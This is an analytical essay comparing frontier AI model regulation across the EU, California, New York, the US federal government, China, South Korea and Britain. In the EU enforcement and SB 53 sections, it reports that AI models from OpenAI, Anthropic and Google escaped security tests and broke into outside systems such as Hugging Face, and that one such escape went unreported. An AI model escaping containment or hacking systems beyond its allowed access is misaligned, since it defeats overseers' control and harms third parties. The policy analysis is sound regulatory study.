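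If Mistral used as many training tokens as Meta did that month, Mistral Large 2 was in the strict tier. Mistral Large 3 has more than five times as many total parameters, but it would need about three times as many tokens to reach that tier. A European company may therefore have entered the strict tier in 2024 and then left it with a bigger model. DeepSeek's model was at a third of the threshold, although it matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on many tests. The threshold now benefits efficient developers in any country more than it benefits European ones.

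OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all trained models using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Aleph Alpha, one of the two companies that the governments fought for in 2023, probably never will. In 2024 it turned from training large models to helping businesses and governments use AI, so it had little use for the concessions sought on its behalf.

The Commission can change the threshold as the technology develops, and a new figure just above Mistral's largest model would be suspicious.

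### The code of practice

The law requires developers to assess and reduce risks, but it doesn't specify how. The AI Office started work on a code of practice in September 2024 with almost 1,000 participants, according to Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice*. It published the code in July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the third chapter, on safety and security, is only for those in the strict tier.

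A company that signs the safety chapter must decide in advance how much risk it will accept and what it will do if a model exceeds that level. Before releasing a model, the company tests it and normally brings in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. It reports the results to the AI Office. After a serious cybersecurity breach, it has five days to file a first report.

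Much of this was familiar to the leading developers, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks that tied safeguards to dangerous capabilities. The inclusion of independent evaluators was a bigger change, and it restored part of the audit that the negotiators had dropped in 2023.

Signing the code is voluntary, as it would have been under the three governments' proposal, but here a company that refuses still has to obey the law and convince the AI Office in some other way that it does. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law. The big Chinese developers were not on the list.

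A week before the code came out, more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause both the model duties and the high-risk duties for two years. The Commission refused. Mistral signed the code anyway, so it evidently thought it could comply with rules it had just asked to postpone. A company loses almost nothing by asking for a delay, so such letters are weak evidence of how heavy the burden is.

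### The amendment of July 2026

A year later, the executives got half of what they had asked for. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems but did not change the start date of the duties for general-purpose models.

| Duties | Who has to comply | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Model developers | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | Unchanged |
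| High-risk uses, such as credit scoring | Companies that supply or use the systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Mainly manufacturers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission expected its proposals to lower businesses' compliance costs. Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany wanted to go further and ease the rules for industrial AI, because other laws already covered many of the products. Siemens wanted an end to "double regulation", according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead negotiator, replied that moving whole sectors out of the AI Act would split it into "twelve separate compliance logics". Talks collapsed over the dispute in spring 2026, and Merz's coalition partners, the Social Democrats, opposed him, according to The EU AI Act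 Newsletter. Thirty-one campaign groups had asked the Commission in September 2025 not to delay the law (Agence Europe's *NGOs and civil society urge European Commission not to postpone implementation*).

Siemens has a point about duplication. Medical device law already requires the maker of an X-ray machine to prove that the machine is safe, and a second set of documents may add little. But a delay doesn't remove the duplication, because the maker still has to produce the second set later.

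A better argument for the delay is that member states weren't ready. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission their contact point for market surveillance. Companies would struggle to comply where no authority was in place. But some of the governments that wanted more time had helped cause the problem.

In 2023 Germany said that the danger lay in applications, and it opposed binding duties for models. In 2026 it wanted lighter rules for a large group of applications, while the model duties stayed in force. This shift is hard to explain by a consistent view of where the risk lies. The chancellor had changed in between, and Merz was talking about industrial products rather than every use of AI. But both positions favoured the German companies that had most to lose at the time, first Aleph Alpha and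 then manufacturers like Siemens.

The EU as a whole followed a similar pattern. It kept the duties that fall most heavily on American developers and postponed those that fall on its own manufacturers and banks. This also has an innocent explanation. By 2026 the duties for general-purpose models already applied and had a finished code of practice, while the duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply and had no finished code.

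### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million limit applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million, so one with €100 million in sales risks a fine of up to 15% of them, compared with 3% for one with €10 billion. Lawmakers who were mainly trying to protect start-ups would have capped fines at the lower of the two amounts.

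In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

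On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers in the strict tier (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*), so European developers were not exempt. In September a Commission spokesman told the developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

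According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission also admitted that OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an earlier escape in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The reporting system depends on developers, as California's depended on Cruise, and an office that never receives a report may not know there was anything to investigate.

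By October the office was asking OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the summer's incidents. It had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It is a product law centered on when a company puts something on the market, and these models were still being tested. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no consensus on how the powers apply before release. The Commission says the duties begin with a model's main training run and last until its retirement. Its reading makes more sense for safety, because a model that can break out of a test is dangerous before anyone can buy it. But the Act has no equivalent of the German permit for testing driverless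 cars, which requires a person on site who can override the vehicle.

Even the power to withdraw a model may achieve little. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out that a developer can say it has shut down the offending model and is using a different one. He suggested that regulators specify what they could demand instead, such as cutting off internet access until the developer fixes the problem.

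On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Two days later the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*), and it had not yet fined anyone under the rules for general-purpose models.

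The incidents are enough to explain why the Commission chose these two companies, but both are American, so there will probably be complaints that Europe is punishing foreigners. Google disclosed a similar escape in September and does not appear in the reported cases, so the Commission is not pursuing every large American developer. Nobody can tell whether it would be as firm with Mistral until a Mistral model does something comparable.

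## Frontier model rules in California, New York and Washington

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies most likely to face the first cases under the EU's AI Act, both have their head offices in San Francisco. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A year later he signed one that requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but never requires them to delay a release. New York then rewrote its own, stricter law to resemble California's. The federal government has been trying to override such laws since 2025, often citing China as a reason, but had not succeeded by early December 2026.

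### What California rejected and what it passed

The table compares the vetoed text in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills.

| Duty | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
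| **Changing the threshold** | A state agency, by regulation | The legislature, on a department's advice |
| **Safety framework** | Written before training, to a standard of reasonable care | Published; the developer decides what it promises |
| **Release** | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a summary of risk assessments by release day |
| **Shutdown** | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No duty |
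| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Audits** | Independent, every year from 2026 | None |
| **Whistleblowers** | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who work on serious safety risks |
| **Penalties and liability** | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

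SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and comparable disasters, and would have let the state sue those that didn't. SB 53 instead requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own rules. A company that promises little therefore runs less legal risk than one that promises a lot, although customers and journalists can compare their published rules.

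The penalties differ in size and in what triggers them. For a model that cost $200 million in computing, SB 1047 allowed penalties of up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for a missing document, but caps fines at $1 million per violation. The EU could fine a developer with $10 billion in revenue up to $300 million.

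The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline for reporting it. SB 1047 covered a model that acted on its own or escaped its controls, if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. When OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face in 2026, there was no sign that anyone was hurt. SB 53 therefore probably did not require a report, unless the models had deceived OpenAI in that way.

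SB 53 covers models that developers use only internally, an area where British MPs found too few controls. The largest developers normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from this internal use every three months. Both bills also included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, which would support the industry without weakening a safety rule. Under SB 53, the planning starts only once legislators fund it.

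### The veto and the expert report

Newsom (2024) began his case against SB 1047 by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He warned that the bill might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement". The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, thanked him and said the bill would have put at tremendous risk California's position as the global hub of innovation.

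He also argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky, and he thought it wasn't based on evidence about how AI systems develop. But he rejected the idea that California should wait for a catastrophe or leave national security risks to Washington.

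The first two objections cannot have been decisive, because Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same faults. It adds a revenue test, so it focuses even more on the biggest companies, and it also ignores what a model is used for. The main changes were in the burden on developers and the evidence available to Newsom.

The evidence came from a group of experts Newsom enlisted after the veto, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, quotes their June 2025 report at length. The experts recommended publishing safety practices, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders evaluate the models. They wanted to prevent AI developers from concealing their own research, as tobacco companies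 had concealed their knowledge that smoking caused cancer.

Legislators accepted most of the disclosure requirements but dropped the outside checks. Until September 2025, SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030. Then, "to address opposition concerns", they removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. As a result, an outside tester who finds that a developer has lied about its safeguards has less protection than the developer's own safety staff.

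These amendments are the clearest sign of the industry's influence. Legislators may have feared losing the companies, but they also needed the signature of Governor Newsom, who had vetoed the last attempt. Newsom's aim is clearer. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as good for both safety and innovation, and he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

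Legislators narrowed the definition of an incident, so the state receives fewer reports of near misses. This weakens the argument that a legislature concerned only with safety might also have started with disclosure, to learn from incident reports what a stricter law should cover.

### What developers asked for and paid for

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI warned that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that moving would not help them, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. According to Bustamante, he had already dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury that August in response to industry advice. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, supported it.

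Anthropic backed SB 53 outright. It told the committee that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It also warned that without a law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety programmes to compete. This resembles Laufer and colleagues' finding that companies can gain from a rule that binds them all. By Anthropic's account, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar practices, so the law would have done little to burden these competitors, even if Anthropic wanted it to.

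Three trade associations, including CalChamber, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. They wanted 60 days to correct violations. They also objected to the revenue test, citing DeepSeek as an example of a small company that can build dangerous models. The governor's experts had made the same point. But removing the test would not have brought DeepSeek-V3 under the law, because training it took about a thirtieth of the computation at which the law applies. A state trying to protect its own companies would be unlikely to write a law that exempts their best-known Chinese rival.

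OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, almost seven times as much as the year before, and Anthropic spent $720,000. Election spending soon far exceeded these sums. In August 2025 a political group called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group wants a single, light federal standard, and its first target was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's frontier law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports safeguards.

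### New York comes down to California's level

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | New York, as passed in June 2025 | New York, from January 2027 | California |
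|---|---|---|---|
| **Main duties fall on** | Developers that spend enough on computing | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| **Incident reports** | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| **Maximum penalty** | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| **Can an agency write further rules?** | No | Yes, the Department of Financial Services | Only to recognise federal reporting rules |

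Hochul complained that the original bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The complaint is fair, but the bill could have been clarified without cutting the fines by 90%. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the final law closely follows California's, apart from its rules on incidents, ownership disclosures, penalties and oversight.

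Oversight could become the most important difference. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The office can write binding rules, so New York could become the stricter state without another vote in the legislature.

New York's amendments reversed the usual "California effect", because California's lighter law led New York to weaken a stricter one. New York did so even though no leading developer has its head office there, whereas the vehicle cases suggest that a government keeps strict rules until a local company stands to lose from them. Developers operating in both states had good reason to want a single set of duties. Federal pressure may have mattered too, because President Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws eight days before Hochul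 signed.

### Can a state regulate the companies it hosts?

California's robotaxi permit rules show that a state can be strict with its own leading companies. SB 53 also regulates local companies, but less strictly. Waymo had to satisfy two agencies before it could sell driverless rides in San Francisco, while OpenAI can release a model from the same city once it has published the required documents. Both companies are based in California, so their location cannot explain why the state treats them differently.

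A better explanation is who wrote the rules. Agencies without an industrial aim wrote most of the robotaxi rules, while the governor and legislature, who have to worry about jobs and tax revenue, settled the model rules themselves. No California agency had ever licensed anything like a language model. Robotaxis had also blocked fire engines in full view of voters, whereas the disasters that SB 53 is meant to prevent had not happened.

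### Federal attempts to override the states

In January 2025 Trump revoked a Biden administration order that had required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. He replaced it with a policy of keeping America dominant in AI. His AI Action Plan that July described a race for global dominance and told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain funds.

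| Date | Attempt to override state laws | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House votes to stop states enforcing AI laws for ten years | Senate removes the ban in July by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Trump orders agencies to challenge state AI laws | State laws remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides them |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act would override state laws for three years | Sponsors rewrite it |
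| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act would override fewer state laws | Sent to committee |

The December order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 conflicting ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also set up a group of government lawyers to sue states. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That is right about a president acting alone, but an agency can sometimes override state law, though only with power that Congress has given it.

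The two bills of 2026 offered the states something in return. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, spent seven weeks revising it. The resulting FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents to a new Commerce Department official and submit to independent audits, according to Capitol Releases.

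The FRONTIER Act would restore the audits that California dropped, which counts against the idea that national governments are always more lenient than host states. It would cover companies based on their spending on AI research, so a developer that spends heavily would be covered even if it had few sales. But Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations of the federal rules. The bill would also override some state safeguards, so employees could have less protection than they do now.

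Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committees by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the differences between states to survive but think a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible.

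Trump's statements about AI changed over the autumn. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). In October he set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

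These positions are compatible if "guardrails" means voluntary testing of the kind Trump ordered in June. The harder line may also reflect his audience of foreign governments, whose rules could bind American developers abroad. By early December, neither statement had led to a new legal duty for developers.

At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal AI department. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the list of traits would cover existing models. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, but both bans remain proposals.

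### Would safety rules hand the lead to China?

Opponents of regulation argue that every hour an American developer spends on compliance helps a Chinese developer catch up. The strength of this argument depends on how burdensome the rule is, how large the American lead is and whether the government has other ways to protect that lead.

The cost of complying with SB 53 seems small, since the major developers already published safety frameworks. The trade associations complained about fines and deadlines, but the parts of their letter that the committee printed contain no estimate of the cost. If a developer needed 40 extra people at $400,000 each, it would spend $16 million a year, which is 3.2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.16% for one with $10 billion. That cost could hurt a company near the threshold but would hardly affect the leaders on whom the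 race with China depends.

Delay would be more serious, but SB 53 lets a developer publish its report on the day it releases the model. Even a rule that held back every release by two weeks would shorten the lead by about two weeks in total, rather than two weeks per release, because developers could keep using each model for their own research while they waited. The loss could be larger if lost sales also slowed research.

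In December 2026 the strongest public models were American, and the best Chinese ones were some months behind. Abiri cites a gap of 2%, but that figure comes from early 2025 and an older generation of models. A lead of several months is enough for American developers to comply with a documentation rule and stay ahead, but it might not be enough if they had to go through a long approval process like the ones for driverless vehicles.

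The argument has more force against SB 1047. The bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, but its duty of reasonable care extended to many copies that other people had modified. That duty would have been risky for a company like Meta, which published its models' weights. If American companies had stopped publishing weights, anyone who wanted a downloadable model would have had more reason to choose a Chinese one. This was a reason to rewrite those provisions, but it does not explain why legislators later dropped the audits.

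Chip export controls can protect America's lead in AI without placing any duty on its AI developers. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Since 19 November 2026 it has also required licences for such chips in data centres anywhere that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this remote access entirely. If so, the controls would slow one of China's leading developers by months, far more than SB 53 could plausibly slow an American one.

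The export controls cost American industry money. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 after the government restricted sales of a chip made for China. The controls also encourage Chinese companies to design their own chips.

The administration has not always put its lead over China first. On 8 December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. Three days later he signed the order against state AI laws. Supporters argued that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology. But a government worried mainly about losing its lead would have worried more about the chip sales than about safety reports published online. A wish to help American companies, both Nvidia and the developers, explains the two decisions better than fear of China does.

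The November 2026 rule is more consistent with that fear, and in early December Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill. If the controls lengthen the American lead, they weaken the case against domestic safety rules, because in Jensen and colleagues' model a developer that is far ahead can be careful with less risk of being overtaken.

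## Model rules in China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China requires developers, including those that American politicians cite as a reason for light rules, to get government clearance before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. It imposed this duty in 2023, after softening a stricter draft in ways that helped its industry. South Korea put industry promotion and safety duties into one law, then suspended the fines. Britain promised a law in 2024 but has not introduced one, and its business secretary now says such a law could leave the country without access to the best models.

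### What China removed from its draft

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than a month after Baidu first showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot. The final text came out on 10 July and took effect on 15 August. Sun and Zeng compare the two versions article by article in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*.

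| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | Ensure that it is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve its quality |
| **Illegal output** | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, remove it and report it; no retraining deadline |
| **Security assessment** | Every public service | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
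| **Fines** | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None in the measures themselves |
| **Profiling of users** | Banned | Ban dropped |
| **Users' real names** | Provider must check them | Requirement dropped |
| **Research and in-house use** | Unclear | Exempt if the organisation offers no service to the Chinese public |

Some of these changes can be explained without industrial strategy. A developer that trains a model on billions of web pages cannot guarantee that every page is accurate, so the draft's data rule would have been impossible to obey. The fines were trivial for a company like Baidu, since 100,000 yuan was about $14,000. Officials can still suspend a service under the final text.

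Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key Takeaways from China’s Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023) lists the ban on profiling users among the deleted requirements, along with the name checks and the retraining deadline. Companies could easily have complied with the profiling ban, so practicality does not explain its removal. The narrower security assessment, which the Library of Congress (2023) also describes, exempted companies whose services were unlikely to sway the public.

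Sun and Zeng think that feedback from companies, including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from state-linked research institutes influenced the revision. The CAC had drafted the measures, but six other bodies joined it in issuing the final text, including the industry and science ministries and the economic planning commission. Three new articles encourage innovation, shared training data and the development of chips and algorithms. Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, reported that China's second-ranking leader publicly supported the big technology companies that same week. The government explained that it placed "equal emphasis on development and security".

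The final text is stricter towards foreign companies. It covers any service that the Chinese public can use, wherever the provider is, and lets the CAC have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. This power did little to protect Baidu from OpenAI at the time, because OpenAI already refused ChatGPT registrations from China. But people were buying ChatGPT logins on the shopping site Taobao, and blocking the service would close that route.

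### Control of content and control of capabilities

A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the CAC. Haldanes, a Hong Kong law firm, describes a second filing specifically for generative AI. In practice, filing works much like pre-approval. According to Sun and Zeng, eleven companies had reportedly completed their algorithm filings and "received approval" to serve the public by 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the measures took effect. Baidu had opened Ernie Bot to everyone a few days earlier. The system therefore delayed public launches, but only briefly for the first companies to complete the process.

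Chinese officials judge these services mainly by their output. Companies should prepare at least 2,000 test questions under China's 2024 technical guidelines, which PAI Platform lists as in force alongside a newer national standard. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of harmless ones. A 95% refusal rate may be good enough for insults or banned political opinions, but it is far too low for requests for instructions on making a nerve agent, because answering even one in twenty would be disastrous.

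Labelling rules also concern content. Asia Growth Partners' *Generative AI Services Interim Measures* notes that the 2023 measures already required providers to label what their models generate. More detailed rules that took effect in September 2025 require both labels that people can see or hear and hidden labels in a file's data. A label can help someone recognise a fake photograph, but it does not limit a model's ability to write malicious software.

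China's guidance on dangerous capabilities is in a separate, non-binding document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and updated a year later. It discusses the use of AI to make weapons and the possibility that people lose control of AI. The government put a comprehensive AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, according to Morrison Foerster's *China*, but the country still had no such law in January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World* (2026). None of the measures described here sets a computation threshold or requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities before training a model or using it internally.

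The research exemption widens this gap. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests. If an unreleased model did the same in a Chinese laboratory, the 2023 measures would not cover it, though China's hacking laws would. The exemption is useful to companies, universities and state researchers. It is easy to defend for small experiments but harder to defend for the most capable models.

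Industrial strategy explains what the Chinese government removed from the draft better than what it kept. The remaining checks slow down Chinese companies and exist because the Communist Party wants to control public speech. In American tests, DeepSeek's models often repeated the party's narratives and were easy to jailbreak, which is consistent with this explanation.

### South Korea's law for promotion and safety

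South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The act provides for a national committee chaired by the president, a policy centre to help develop the industry, and a safety research institute, according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* sorts the duties into three groups. Companies have to be open about generative and high-impact AI, developers of frontier models have to manage safety risks, and those responsible for high-impact systems in sensitive fields have further duties. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that a single system can be in more than one group.

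South Korea's frontier duties generally start at 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in California and ten times the EU's. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains that the draft rules added risk-based criteria, so computation alone may not bring a model under them. A developer whose model is covered must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, manage incidents and report the results.

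Meanwhile, the government was paying for Korean models. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI, to build foundation models with state help, including computing power and data. It planned to drop the weaker teams in stages, and eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI a week before the Act took effect.

The models these teams had built by then used far too little computation in training for the frontier duties to apply. SK Telecom's A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters but uses about 33 billion for each token, and the company trained it on roughly 10 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × (3.3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³, or 2 × 10²⁴, operations, which is 2% of the threshold. Later Korean models may be much larger.

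The 10²⁶ threshold was already familiar from American rules, and it was convenient to copy for a government that did not want its own developers to carry the heaviest duties. The ministry probably did not choose it to spare SK Telecom in particular, since the EU's lower threshold would also have spared the company's A.X K1 model.

### Korea's grace period

The ministry will not normally impose fines for at least a year after the Act took effect. The fines are small, at no more than 30 million won (about $20,000), and cover offences such as ignoring a corrective order or refusing an inspection. The ministry will also put off investigations except in exceptional cases, according to the American International Trade Administration. This concession matters more than the delay in fines, because without investigations officials have to rely on companies to tell them whether they are following the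 law.

The Korean government openly gives an industrial reason for this. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported that the ministry wanted only the "minimum necessary regulation", and Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) says its priority is industrial growth rather than punishing companies. In its announcement of the *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the ministry also promised to help companies meet their obligations during the grace period. Just before the law took effect, an official said parliament had passed it "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going", according to CoinGeek's *South Korea AI Act comes into force with safety measures*.

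Critics think the government has made the law ineffective. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes documents showing that the ministry wanted the grace period to have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". It also notes that the government renamed the National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee, and describes this as a shift from oversight to growth.

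The comparison with a moratorium is fair for enforcement but not for the duties themselves. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that in December 2025 the ministry rejected calls to suspend them. A company that cares about its reputation or expects inspections later therefore has a reason to start complying now.

The grace period is also an odd way to help Korean developers compete with foreign ones. Companies like OpenAI and Google are much closer to the frontier threshold than SK Telecom, so they gain more from relaxed enforcement of the frontier duties. Korean companies gain mainly from relaxed enforcement of the duties on transparency and high-impact uses.

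The Act requires foreign companies to appoint a representative in Korea if they had total revenue of 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users in Korea. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* named the two companies as examples. The requirement is a small burden, and it gives officials somebody to contact, as they already have at companies based in Seoul.

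Japan went further towards promoting AI in its 2025 AI law, asking companies to cooperate with government policy but setting no penalties for those that don't. The government can investigate harmful uses and give advice, but a company that ignores the advice mainly risks bad publicity.

### Britain's missing bill

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government made a similar commitment that July in the King's Speech, which sets out planned laws. By October 2026 it had not introduced any legislation on the subject, according to *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026). The government had gained powers to make AI safety regulations, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, but had not used them.

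The UK government's reasons for delaying its AI bill have changed several times. In early 2025 ministers reportedly delayed it to align with the new American administration. That summer they reportedly wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. In September 2026 a spokesperson conceded that existing rules might not always be enough (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). By December the government wanted international agreement first, through its presidency of the G20 in 2027 (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

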